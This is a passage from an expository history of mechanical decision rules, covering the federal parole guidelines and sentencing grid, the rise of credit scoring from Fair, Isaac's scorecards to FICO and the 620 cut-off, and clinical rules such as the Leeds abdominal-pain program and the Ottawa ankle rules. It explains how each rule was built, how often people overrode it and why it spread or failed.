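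But the score barely improved on Ohlin and Duncan's baseline, the forecast that everyone will do what the majority does. Even in the "poor" group, most people succeeded. Failures outnumbered successes only among the four people who scored 0, so using the score to predict individual failures would have prevented two errors in 1,581 cases. Weak prediction had put other boards off, but the federal board needed a defensible way to decide how long to keep each prisoner, not a way to pick out the failures.

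A 1977 revision used larger samples, with 2,497 prisoners to construct the score and 2,149 to validate it. It cut the score to seven items, although the board had once rejected a table partly for having only seven factors. The revision dropped the items on schooling and family plans. Most of the remaining items concerned the prisoner's criminal record, and Harcourt sees a general move in that direction among such tools over the century.

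### The grid, and one case worked through

The score was one side of a grid, and the severity of the offence was the other. Each cell gave the customary time in prison, in months, for an adult who had behaved well inside. These are the ranges in force in late 1975, as Hoffman (1975), in *Federal Parole Guidelines*, sets them out:

| Severity, with examples | Very good (9–11) | Good (6–8) | Fair (4–5) | Poor (0–3) |
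|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: minor theft, immigration offences | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low moderate: small frauds, draft offences | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
| Moderate: theft of one car, forgery of $1,000–19,999 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High: burglary of a bank, organised car theft | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high: robbery, extortion | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |

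A sixth category, for crimes such as kidnapping and murder, had no ranges because there were few cases and they varied too much.

One of Hoffman's examples is a man who forged $10,000 and scored 6. A man could reach that score by earning one point each for having only two earlier convictions, only one earlier spell in prison, a first commitment at 20, no car theft, no opiate habit and a steady job before his arrest. He would get no points for a revoked parole, unfinished schooling or plans to live alone. Forgery of that size counted as moderate severity, and for a moderate offense and a "good" score the guideline range was 16 to 20 months. The forger had served 12 months, and the board found no reason to go outside the range, so it scheduled a review for six months later, when he would have served 18. Such reviews usually ended in parole, as 81 percent of the 3,290 regular reviews did in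 the first half of 1975.

The offence counted for much more than the prediction. Using the middle of each range, the forger's time would nearly double if he moved from the best risk group to the worst. It would quadruple if he kept his score of 6 but his offence moved from the low to the very high severity row. The grid was therefore a mechanical rule based mostly on how much punishment a crime deserved, with some adjustment for predicted risk.

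The researchers asked board members to rate cases over six months and found that the seriousness of the offence, the prisoner's prospects on parole and conduct in prison largely explained the board's decisions. They worked out the median time that past prisoners had served in each cell of the grid, smoothed out irregularities by eye, and put a range around the result. Gottfredson and colleagues stress that the grid was a description of what the board had been doing and not a judgement of whether it was right. They answered the objection that this would merely entrench existing practice by saying that the board would review the ranges every six months.

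The rule was easy for parole board members to accept because it required them to keep treating the typical case as they always had and to treat similar cases alike.

### Reasons for going outside the range

The guidelines were presumptive, so examiners could override the range or the score itself if they wrote down why and a colleague agreed. In Hoffman's second example, a man convicted of several car thefts had a score of 4 and a range of 26 to 32 months. The board decided to hold him longer and told him this was because his thefts were part of a large criminal conspiracy and he had two recent, serious disciplinary infractions. Common reasons for going below the range included exceptional progress in prison, serious illness and a judgment that the prisoner was a better risk than his score implied.

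In the first four months of the pilot, 37 percent of recommendations fell outside the ranges. In the first half of 1975, 16.2 percent of 5,993 initial decisions did, slightly more of them below the range than above. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, since Hoffman counted a decision as inside the guidelines if the judge's sentence had left the board no choice. We also can't tell from the low rate how much the grid changed decisions, because the researchers had based the ranges on the board's existing practice.

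Gottfredson and colleagues did not want the override rate to fall much further. They aimed for ranges that fitted about 80 percent of cases, because they thought examiners who almost never met an exception would stop looking for one. Examiners might have to explain departing from the ranges too rarely as well as too often. Grove and Meehl later advised allowing overrides only with strong justification. The parole researchers also wanted justification, but they treated regular overrides as a sign that the guidelines were working well and as information for revising the grid.

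The board benefited considerably from this arrangement. Prisoners kept suing, but courts generally accepted the new letters. One federal court remarked in 1975 that a prisoner "could hardly ask for a more objective and informative evaluation". The members also kept their authority and arguably increased it. Examiners now handled ordinary cases within limits set by the full board, while the board decided exceptional cases, monitored each examiner's departures from the grid and could change the grid whenever it liked. Subordinates lost the most discretion, as the status explanation would predict.

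At a seminar in the mid-1970s, state and federal parole board members listed the good and bad points of guidelines. The good points included a defence against charges of capriciousness, help in training new members, time saved on routine cases and greater equity, but not better prediction. The members listed greater openness to the public as both a good point and a bad one.

### From parole to sentencing

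Gottfredson and Wilkins had noticed that the federal parole board was in effect doing deferred sentencing. A judge might impose nine years, but the prisoner was usually eligible for parole after three, and the board chose the actual release date. The grid relied almost entirely on information known on the day of sentencing, so there was no obvious reason to make the prisoner wait for the board to set a date from it.

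Congress drew that conclusion in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which abolished parole for future federal offenders and created the US Sentencing Commission. The commission published its first guidelines manual in 1987 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Sentencing Process*, 2026). The new grid again combined the seriousness of the offence, now in 43 levels, with the offender's criminal history, in six categories. The history category was related to the Salient Factor Score, and in 2005 the commission compared how well each predicted reoffending.

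Harcourt notes that most states had tried voluntary sentencing guidelines by the early 1980s and that most later gave them up. The federal guidelines were binding. A judge could depart from the range only for a circumstance that the commission had not adequately considered, and either side could appeal. Judges had not asked for the rule or helped to build it case by case, as the parole board had, and they could not revise it when it gave bad results. Harcourt describes a commission in disarray, whose members had no agreed strategy and pursued different ideas of what guidelines should be.

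Many district judges held the sentencing guidelines unconstitutional. They argued that Congress had given too much lawmaking power to a commission, and that placing the commission in the judicial branch, with judges among its members, violated the separation of powers. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by eight votes to one in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). Antonin Scalia, who had chaired the Administrative Conference soon after it pressed the parole board to reform, dissented.

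*Mistretta* settled that judges had to follow the guidelines, but not whether this was good policy. Judges complained about the manual's instruction to give little weight to an offender's age, education or family ties, which many of them thought central to a just sentence. They also objected that the guidelines had shifted discretion to prosecutors instead of eliminating it. A prosecutor's choice of charges strongly influenced the sentencing range, and a defendant who helped the authorities could normally get a lower sentence for it only if the prosecutor requested one. The parole grid had left the power to make exceptions with the decision-makers, whereas the binding guidelines gave much of that power to the prosecutor, who was a party to the case.

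The Supreme Court ended the binding rule on other grounds in *United States v. Booker*, decided on 12 January 2005. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker on evidence of 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, which, with his record, gave a guideline range of up to 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found, on a lower standard of proof, that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the guideline minimum to 30 years, which the judge imposed. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. A different majority of the justices made the guidelines advisory, so judges still had to calculate the range and consider it but could sentence outside it.

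### What judges did with their freedom

For two decades after *Booker*, judges could sentence outside the guideline range in two ways. A departure relied on a ground in the guidelines themselves. A variance, which *Booker* allowed, relies on the statute's general aims of sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* counts 20,577 variances in fiscal 2025, or 31.2 percent of all sentences, up from 25.5 percent in 2016.

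The share of sentences within the range has shown no steady trend. It was 48.6 percent in 2016, about 51 percent in 2018 and 2019, 41.9 percent in 2022 and 51.5 percent in 2025. The national figure depends heavily on the mix of cases. Immigration offences made up 38 percent of the 2025 total, and 69.8 percent of those sentences fell within the range. For all other crimes the share was about 40 percent, and for drug trafficking it was 29 percent.

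Prosecutors had proposed or agreed to a sentence below the guidelines in about 25 percent of all cases, for instance because the defendant had cooperated. Judges went below the guidelines without the prosecution's backing in a little under 19 percent of cases, and above them in just under 5 percent. Judges therefore departed on their own initiative in at most about 23 percent of cases, not far above the 16 to 20 percent that the parole board recorded under a formally stricter rule. Advisory guidelines seem to work much like presumptive ones when judges must calculate them first and explain any departure.

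The sentencing guidelines do less for consistency between courts, which was a major reason for having them. In 2025, judges in the Western District of Texas sentenced within the range in 76.4 percent of cases, and those in the Northern District of California in 11.8 percent. Immigration cases along the border explain some of that gap, but rates also differ widely within single states. In Georgia, the rate was 75.0 percent in the southern district and 35.1 percent in the northern one.

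Judges had meanwhile come to prefer variances to departures. The National Law Review attributes this partly to a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Irizarry v. United States*, under which judges did not have to give the parties advance notice of a variance, as they had to for a departure. In November 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission removed departures from the manual. The commission has changed its statistics to match, so figures from fiscal 2026 onwards are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

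## Credit scoring in American lending

When a small Californian firm offered American lenders a scoring formula in the late 1950s, almost none of them wanted it. By the early 2000s, most of the country's mortgages involved the firm's scores. Lenders resisted at first even though consumer lending looks like an easier setting for a formula than parole or sentencing. A lender handles thousands of similar applications, learns within a few years which borrowers paid, and keeps the profit from any improvement in its predictions.

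### Lending by judgment

In the 1950s many American households borrowed small sums from finance companies with offices on high streets and in shopping centres. State laws capped their interest at between 1.5 and 3.5 percent a month, so profit depended on keeping clerical costs down. *What Lenders See* (2012), the sociologist Martha Poon's history of the scorecard, draws on the trade conferences of the time. It describes managers who thought that staff secured repayment after granting a loan, by keeping in touch with the borrower, rescheduling payments and chasing arrears. "You can't lose money on an honest man with a job" was a slogan of National City Bank of New York.

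Credit scorecards competed with cruder mechanical rules as well as with expert judgment. Many lenders used "blackballs", rules that excluded everyone in a suspect group. *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (Fishelson-Holstine, 2004), an account from inside the scoring industry, describes a series of hurdles that an applicant had to clear one by one, so that no strength could make up for a weakness. A clerk could apply such rules mechanically, but they were based on custom rather than on a study of which loans had gone bad.

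### Fifty letters and one reply

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac & Company in 1956. They came from operations research, which uses mathematics to help run organisations, and they proposed to use a lender's old files to estimate the odds that a new applicant would repay. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders. The only reply came from a St. Louis subsidiary of American Investment, the fourth-largest finance company. Fair, Isaac installed its first two scorecards there in 1958, and by 1969 seven regional versions covered American Investment's 800 offices.

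Poon's explanation for the other 49 is that lenders were not worried about bad debts. National City Bank lost only 0.3 percent of its outstanding loans in 1953, while the cost of interviewing, bookkeeping and collecting took up much of its income. A scorecard helped only with bad debts, and it was expensive. One small bank reported in 1948 that it made 776 loans a year and a profit of about $6,800. The base price of a scorecard in 1976 was about $32,000, roughly two years of that bank's profit after adjusting for inflation. Scoring also required old records, which managers were throwing away to save space.

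The president of American Investment, the lender that answered the letter, said in 1961 that the loans the company had written off came to only slightly less than its net profit of $7.1 million. That is about 3.5 percent of the $203 million it had out on loan in 1959, more than ten times National City's rate. One customer cannot prove much, but this suggests that lenders may have been more open to credit scoring when their losses were large enough to notice.

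### Building and using a scorecard

Fair, Isaac built each scorecard from the lender's own closed accounts. Its analysts toured branch offices photographing handwritten ledger cards, and women working from home near the firm's offices coded the handwriting for a computer. The analysts needed each borrower's application information and a record of how the loan had turned out. They also had to decide what counted as a "bad" loan. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, notes that it could mean one missed payment or three months without a payment, depending on the lender.

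A statistical method called discriminant analysis then found the combination of facts that best separated good accounts from bad ones. Clerks had to add up the points by hand, so a card worked best with ten to twelve questions. These are some of the rows on a specimen that Fair, Isaac printed for its customers in 1977:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Bank account: none / savings only / checking only / both | 10 / 20 / 28 / 34 |
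| Years at address: under 3.5 / 3.5 to 7.5 / 7.5 or more | 30 / 38 / 42 |
| Finance company loans: any / none | 0 / 22 |
| Bad marks at the credit bureau: none / one / two or more | 16 / −13 / −40 |
| Credit inquiries in six months: none or one / two / three / four or more | 10 / −2 / −4 / −10 |

A credit bureau collects repayment records from many lenders. One bad mark in these records lowered an applicant's score by 29 points compared with a clean record, but having both kinds of bank account added 24 points compared with having neither. Under a blackball rule, the lender could have rejected the applicant for the bad mark alone.

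The lender then chose a cut-off. On one scale from the 1970s, every 20 points doubled the odds of repayment. Applicants scoring 200 to 219 included ten good borrowers for every bad one, those scoring 220 to 239 included 20, and those scoring 280 or more included 160. If a lender makes a profit G on a good loan and a loss L on a bad one, lending pays when

odds of repayment > L / G

A lender that makes $20 on each good loan and loses $400 on each bad one breaks even at odds of 20 to 1, so it would set its cut-off score at 220.

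The scorecards shared a weakness with Burgess's parole table, because the files covered only applicants the lender had accepted. Fair, Isaac tried to correct for this by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the data.

### What persuaded lenders

Fair, Isaac could not tell lenders how much a scorecard would save them in bad debts, because they barely knew their own costs. It found a saving they could see by rearranging the card so that a clerk first added up the points from the application form. If the subtotal was very high or very low, the lender could decide at once, without paying $1.25 for a credit bureau report.

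The scorecard also gave head office control over its branches. Branch managers had each interpreted instructions to increase lending or cut losses in their own way, but a cut-off score meant the same thing in every branch. An executive could raise it by 20 points and roughly predict the effect on losses. The executives who bought scorecards gained authority, and the branch staff who lost it had little say in the purchase. This fits the status explanation well and helps explain why lenders applied scores more strictly than parole boards had applied their tables.

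Volume mattered most once banks began issuing credit cards to many people. Fishelson-Holstine, a Fair Isaac executive, dates wide acceptance of scoring to the early 1970s, when bank cards had become well established. By the end of the decade, 60 percent of the largest banks and 70 percent of finance companies used scores for at least one type of credit. Fair Isaac, which sold scoring systems, claimed that a lender switching from judgment could cut its losses by 20 to 30 percent while making as many loans, or make 20 to 30 percent more loans for the same losses. Lenders could check these figures against their own accounts more easily than any parole board could check similar claims.

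### How the law came to favour the formula

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Age caused particular trouble. MasterCharge turned down one retired couple in New Jersey who had an income of over $14,000, $50,000 in securities and a flat they owned outright. The husband concluded that retirement alone had counted against them.

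Fair, Isaac and its customers opposed much of this law. The retailer Montgomery Ward, which used 26 scorecards, told Congress that no one was ever refused on a single ground under a formula and that the weight given to each fact had to be based on experience. Critics had evidence that weights based on experience could discriminate by race. A trial scoring guide at Household Finance had reportedly given seven points to a white applicant, four to one of Spanish origin and none to a black one. Household said it had dropped the guide in 1970 and that its final version ignored race.

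Earl Isaac once settled an argument at Household by building scorecards with and without race and showing that they performed equally well. But the test covered only people Household had already lent to. As Poon points out, its staff might have accepted only those black applicants who most resembled their best white customers.

Bill Fair told a Senate hearing in the late 1970s that a lender should be free to use race if it predicted repayment. He argued that if Congress wanted to favour a group, it should name the group and the size of the advantage, so that everyone could see and measure it. Banning facts from the formula, he said, would make predictions worse without guaranteeing the group anything. Congress rejected this view, and the ban on using race applied to both credit scores and loan officers.

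The Federal Reserve's rules for applying the Act, known as Regulation B, nevertheless gave special status to scoring systems that were "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a lender had to derive the system from the records of recent creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, design it for a legitimate business purpose, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The regulation classed any other system as judgmental.

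The law let a validated scoring system use age in a way that it forbade to loan officers relying on judgment. The system could award points for age as long as it did not mark down applicants aged 62 or over. A loan officer could consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's present income would last.

The formula was also easier to defend in court. Under the "effects test", borrowed from employment law, an applicant could challenge a practice that harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender then had to show that the practice was related to creditworthiness. The applicant could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that served the lender equally well. A lender with a scorecard could answer with a validation study, while one that relied on its staff's impressions had little evidence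 to offer. In 1976 the magazine of the American Bankers Association told banks with many consumer loans that if they were not yet scoring applicants, they "had better start doing so – fast, and well".

The law also required lenders to explain refusals, and they could use a scorecard to identify the items on which an applicant had lost points. But according to Poon, one of Fair, Isaac's standard reasons for refusal, which concerned where the applicant lived, offended people enough to prompt a bill against it.

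Poon concludes that Fair, Isaac lost the argument over what fairness meant, but that the resulting law helped sell its product. Liability explains a good deal of the adoption of credit scoring, but it cannot explain how the trend began. According to Fair, Isaac's own history, lenders were becoming more receptive to scores in about 1972, two years before the law passed.

Liability also discouraged overrides. Lenders call an override low-side if it grants a loan despite a failing score, and high-side if it refuses one despite a passing score. In 1999 the Justice Department settled a discrimination case against Deposit Guaranty, a bank that used scores but let its officers override them freely. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), a collection of statements from both sides of the debate, lawyers for the bankers' association and for Fair, Isaac blame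 the officers' discretion rather than the formula. They had an interest in saying so, but bank examiners also treat frequent overrides as a warning sign. The federal parole researchers had wanted about 20 percent of cases to fall outside their guidelines, but a lender with that many exceptions would have to show that it was not making them mainly for white applicants.

### From each lender's score to everyone's

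Early scorecards estimated how an applicant would probably behave with one lender, given how that lender chose customers and pursued debts. The same person could therefore be a good risk for one company and a poor risk for another. In the late 1970s Fair, Isaac began building scores from credit bureau data alone, so that banks could choose people to offer cards to before they applied. In 1989 it released a general score, soon known as the FICO score, that any lender could buy from a bureau, which allowed different lenders to judge a person's risk by the same score.

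Mortgage lenders came to scoring late. Most of them sell their loans, and the biggest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies Congress created to keep money flowing into housing. In 1995 both recommended FICO scores, and mortgage lenders quickly adopted them. Brokers, insurers, rating agencies and investors could all get the same number without meeting the borrower. Legibility best explains this stage, which resembles Porter's account of numbers as a substitute for personal trust, except that the outsiders who needed to check the decision were buyers of the loan, not the public. Borrowers could not readily see their own scores until a 2000 California law and the threat of a federal one led the company behind FICO scores to sell them access.

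Freddie Mac also introduced Loan Prospector in 1995, an automated underwriting system that assesses a whole mortgage application by combining the borrower's credit record with income, debts and the property's value. Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn compared the program with human underwriters in a 2002 article, *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*. According to Inside Mortgage Finance, they found that the program predicted default better and was less discriminatory. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, so they were assessing their employer's product.

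Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), published near the peak of the housing boom, pointed out that automated underwriting systems ignored rent and utility payments and could not assess people with little or no credit history. Their recommendations were also worthless if a lender entered false information, and mortgage fraud was rising.

### The line at 620

In guidelines issued in the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to be especially careful with applicants who scored below 620. The number became a rule of thumb even for subprime loans, which lenders made to riskier borrowers and sold to other investors.

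Borrowers with a credit score of 621 should be almost identical to those with a score of 619, and if anything slightly safer. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used this to test whether lenders had become careless. They studied subprime loans that lenders had sold to be bundled into securities, which pass the borrowers' payments to investors. Among loans made with little proof of income, those just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often than those just below.

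The score could not account for this difference, so it had to come from something the lenders did. Keys and colleagues argue that loans above the line were easier to sell, which gave lenders less reason to find out what the score left out, such as whether a job was secure. The gap appeared only where this kind of information mattered, and not among borrowers who had fully documented their finances, since a careful lender had little left to discover about them.

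Bubb and Kaufman (2014) argue instead, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, that lenders had adopted a credit score of 620 as a screening rule because of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines, and would have looked harder at applicants below it whether or not they meant to sell the loans. On this view, the jump in defaults does not show that selling loans made lenders lax.

The two sides agree that lenders examined people just below the cut-off score more closely than people just above it. Lenders were meant to use the cut-off to decide where to take extra care, but they also used it to decide where they could take less. Peter McCorkell, general counsel of Fair, Isaac, conceded in the Federal Reserve collection that some mortgage lenders relied too much on scores. He noted that the usual scores covered only credit history and had not been designed specifically for mortgages.

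### Racial gaps and errors in the files

Both sides in that collection accept that minority applicants have lower scores on average. The fair-lending consultant Calvin Bradford objects that most people below a typical cut-off would have repaid. He gives a deliberately extreme example with 10,000 minority applicants and 90,000 white applicants. All the minority applicants and 20,000 of the white applicants score below 620, and a tenth of each low-scoring group will default. Rejecting everyone below 620 excludes all 3,000 defaulters, but it also turns away 9,000 minority applicants and 18,000 white applicants who would have repaid. These are 90 percent of all minority applicants and 20 percent of all white applicants.

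McCorkell replies that the fair comparison is with human judgment. Fair, Isaac compared staff decisions about poorer applicants in eight loan portfolios with the decisions its scores would have produced. In every portfolio, lenders using the scores could have accepted significantly more of these applicants without raising the rate of bad loans. In another study, Fair, Isaac found that people in postcodes with large black and Hispanic populations were as risky as people elsewhere with the same score, or slightly riskier, so the scores did not understate their chances of repaying.

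Bradford objects that the first study drew on lenders who already wanted to replace their judgmental systems, which were therefore likely to be poor, and that the second used neighbourhoods in place of individuals and missed minority borrowers who lived elsewhere. These criticisms are fair, but better data would not end the disagreement, because McCorkell wants a score to mean the same risk for everyone, while Bradford wants good borrowers of every race to have similar chances of acceptance. A score can meet the first standard and fail the second, and this conflict later dominated the argument over bail.

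Errors in credit files are a more practical problem, and McCorkell concedes much of it. An underwriter could once disregard an entry that the applicant disputed, but a bureau score stays wrong until the bureau corrects its records. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the score's makers told lenders to ignore scores based on bad data, but some lenders did not bother to document the case. Bradford adds that a lender might fear having to buy the loan back if an investor later saw only the uncorrected file. Refusing the applicant or offering a more expensive loan was safer. The pressure that made lenders consistent could therefore also lead them to repeatedly misjudge someone with a faulty file.

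Bradford also describes a borrower with no late payments whose score was low because he had too many credit lines. He combined his debts, as counsellors often advise, and his score stayed low because he now had too few.

### The rules in 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now administers Regulation B, removed the effects test from it in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau reasoned that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and that those words do not cover unintended effects (KPMG, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change guts the bureau's fair-lending enforcement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and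 Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the bureau's reading.

If the new reading stands, lenders will have less reason to look for a formula that predicts as well with smaller racial gaps. They will still have a reason to prefer formulas to loan officers, because treating similar applicants differently by race remains illegal and a consistent rule is a good defense against that charge.

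Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have begun to accept a rival to the classic FICO score. A 2018 law required their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for approving new scores. In July 2025 the agency said that lenders could use either classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. In April 2026 it announced that the two companies were putting VantageScore into use and that a newer FICO model would follow. These are the first new mortgage credit scores in decades, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models accepted* (2026). FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) gives the rising price of scores as the main reason for the change, rather than any failure of the old score to predict.

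MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption* reported that the rollout began with 21 approved lenders. In September 2026 the two companies opened VantageScore to every lender they deal with. The Mortgage Reports told borrowers that this could help if their FICO score was a few points below a lender's cut-off, because the lender now had a second way to assess them. The change also gives lenders back a little discretion, since they can choose which formula to use.

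## Decision rules at the bedside

Credit scorecards constrained branch staff more than the executives who bought them, but in a hospital the doctor who decides whether to use a rule is often the one it would constrain. In Leeds in 1971, a computer program diagnosed emergency patients with abdominal pain more accurately than senior surgeons did, but it never became routine in British hospitals. A Canadian rule for deciding which injured ankles need an X-ray became routine in Canada and Britain within about a decade, though much less so in some other countries.

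### The Leeds program

If a surgeon delays operating on a patient with sudden abdominal pain, an inflamed appendix may burst, but about half of such patients have nothing that needs an operation. The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built a computer program to help tell the two groups apart. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and examination findings on a printed form, and the program gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses.

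It did this with Bayes's theorem, starting from how common each disease was and adjusting for every finding:

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

In the 1971 trial, 28 percent of patients had appendicitis and 49 percent had pain with no serious cause. Suppose a certain kind of tenderness occurs in 70 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second (both figures are invented). Multiplying each group's share of patients by its rate of tenderness gives 0.196 for appendicitis and 0.098 for harmless pain. A patient with that tenderness is therefore twice as likely to have appendicitis as harmless pain, although harmless pain is more common overall. The method treats each finding as separate evidence, so if two signs usually occur together, it counts much the same evidence twice.

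The trial covered 304 patients at Leeds General Infirmary over eleven months. The program used facts that the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, collected on first seeing the patient, and the surgeons did not see its answers. The program was right in 91.8 percent of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 percent, often several hours later, when the signs had become clearer. If the surgeons had followed the program, they would have performed six unnecessary operations for suspected appendicitis. They performed more than twenty, and left six patients with appendicitis waiting more than eight hours.

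De Dombal did not want doctors to obey his diagnostic program. He compared it to a stethoscope, which nobody describes as making a diagnosis and which a doctor may disregard. He also designed it for doctors who knew nothing about computing. But it first ran on a computer weighing 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes to produce a diagnosis, according to Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026) in *Déjà vu in healthcare AI*.

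The trial ran until August 1972 and covered 552 patients. The surgeons' own diagnoses improved markedly during the trial, and the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 percent. After the trial ended, the figures slipped back towards their old levels. Something about taking part had evidently made the surgeons better, but it was not obvious that the formula was responsible.

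### What the computer added

A much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), followed 16,737 patients at eight hospitals, most of which supplied figures from before and after they introduced the system. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6 percent of cases before and 65.3 percent after. The proportion of appendices that had burst by the time of surgery roughly halved, and operations that found nothing wrong fell from 313 to 174 a year. Deaths also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

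At four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups that used different parts of the system. Doctors who had only the printed form improved from 45.7 to 56.7 percent, and those who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8 percent. More than half of the gain therefore came from the form, which doctors used to ask every patient the same questions. Wong and colleagues conclude that disciplined data collection and other changes in how doctors worked mattered more than the computer's advice. Adams and colleagues consider the contributions of the form and the computer about equal, but on either view a hospital could get much of the benefit without a computer.

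Cost was not a serious obstacle. The equipment cost £2,500 and upkeep £500 a year, and some hospitals also paid a part-time assistant about £3,000 a year. Adams and colleagues estimated direct savings of £210,000 over two years. Time was a bigger problem. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, 30 percent complained that the system was slow to use when they were busy, while only four doctors objected to it on principle. With encouragement from the researchers, doctors consulted the computer themselves in 44.5 percent of cases, and a research assistant consulted it for them in another 29.6 percent.

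Outside the research project, much of this support was missing. Seven health districts in north-west England tried the program in 1987, and only two were still using it routinely a year later. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports three main causes, based on interviews with the people involved: consultants (senior specialists) did not back the program, junior doctors disliked it, and clerical help was insufficient.

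By then doctors also had reason to doubt the program's accuracy. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48 to 59 percent of them, and an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, while the doctors were right in 65 percent. Sutton concluded that programs of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Wong and colleagues report that the program's accuracy at one Scottish centre fell from 78 to 55 percent over 15 years, ending below that of the resident doctors. Susan Clamp, who worked on the original program, recalls that doctors had stopped entering the obvious cases, which would explain part of the fall. Todd and Stamper, in *The Formal Design and Evaluation of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, also give limited accuracy as a reason such programs did not spread.

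The Leeds program outperformed doctors in Leeds, but its advantage shrank or disappeared elsewhere. It is therefore a poor example of doctors rejecting a formula that was plainly better than they were.

### The Ottawa ankle rules

In the early 1990s, emergency departments X-rayed nearly every injured ankle, and most of the images showed no fracture. *A study to develop clinical decision rules* (Stiell, 1991), a master's thesis by an emergency physician in Ottawa, found 70 significant fractures in 689 sets of ankle X-rays. Stiell wanted a rule that would spare many of the other patients an X-ray without missing a fracture.

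*A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992) describes how doctors at two university hospitals recorded 32 standard facts about each patient, first for 155 adults in a pilot and then for 750 in the main study. The researchers looked for a small set of these facts that would identify the fractures. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) describes how they then checked and refined the rules on another 1,032 patients and validated the refined version on 453 more.

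For a patient with pain around the ankle bones, the rule calls for an X-ray if any one of these is true:

- The bone is tender along the back edge or at the tip of the outer ankle bone.
- The bone is tender along the back edge or at the tip of the inner ankle bone.
- The patient could not put weight on the foot just after the injury and cannot take four steps in the emergency department.

A similar set of three checks covers the middle of the foot. There are no points to add up and no probabilities to interpret.

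Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995), in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, taught the rules to more than 200 doctors at eight Canadian hospitals through a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and two posters in each department. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8 percent in the year before to 60.9 percent in the year after, and it fell at every hospital. Among patients without a fracture, those who had no X-ray spent 54 minutes in the department, compared with 87 for those who had one, and their care cost about $70, compared with $162.

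The researchers telephoned patients to check for missed fractures. They found seven among 1,301 people who had gone home without an X-ray and three among 732 who had been X-rayed. The doctor had applied the rules correctly in only one of the seven cases. Six months later, all ten patients had healed normally and none had sued.

The rules were advisory, and in about 5 percent of cases doctors ordered an X-ray that the rules did not require. They found six fractures this way, mostly because a badly swollen ankle had prompted them to order the X-ray. Swelling was a real case of Meehl's broken-leg exception, and overriding the rules carried little risk, since a mistaken override led only to an unnecessary X-ray.

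### Five countries

*Awareness and use of the Ottawa ankle and knee rules* (Graham, Stiell and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of emergency physicians in Canada, Britain, the United States, France and Spain, with 1,769 replies. More than 70 percent of the Canadian and British doctors said they often used the ankle rules, compared with fewer than a third in each of the other countries. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023), a review of earlier and later surveys, gives figures for four of these countries. The last column of the table divides the second figure by the first.

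| Country | Had heard of the rules, percent | Often used them, percent | Users among those who had heard of them, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 91 | 73 | 80 |
| United States | 96 | 31 | 32 |
| France | 69 | 31 | 45 |
| Spain | 21 | 9 | 43 |

Most doctors in Spain had not heard of the rules. Nearly all American doctors had heard of them but most did not use them, so ignorance cannot explain why so few Americans used them.

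All these figures come from doctors' own accounts, which probably overstate use. In a more recent survey of 74 doctors in Riyadh, reported by JUCM, 70 percent said they used the ankle rules but only 36.5 percent applied them consistently. Just 57 percent recognized tenderness at the back of the outer ankle bone as one of the criteria.

### Why the ankle rules did better

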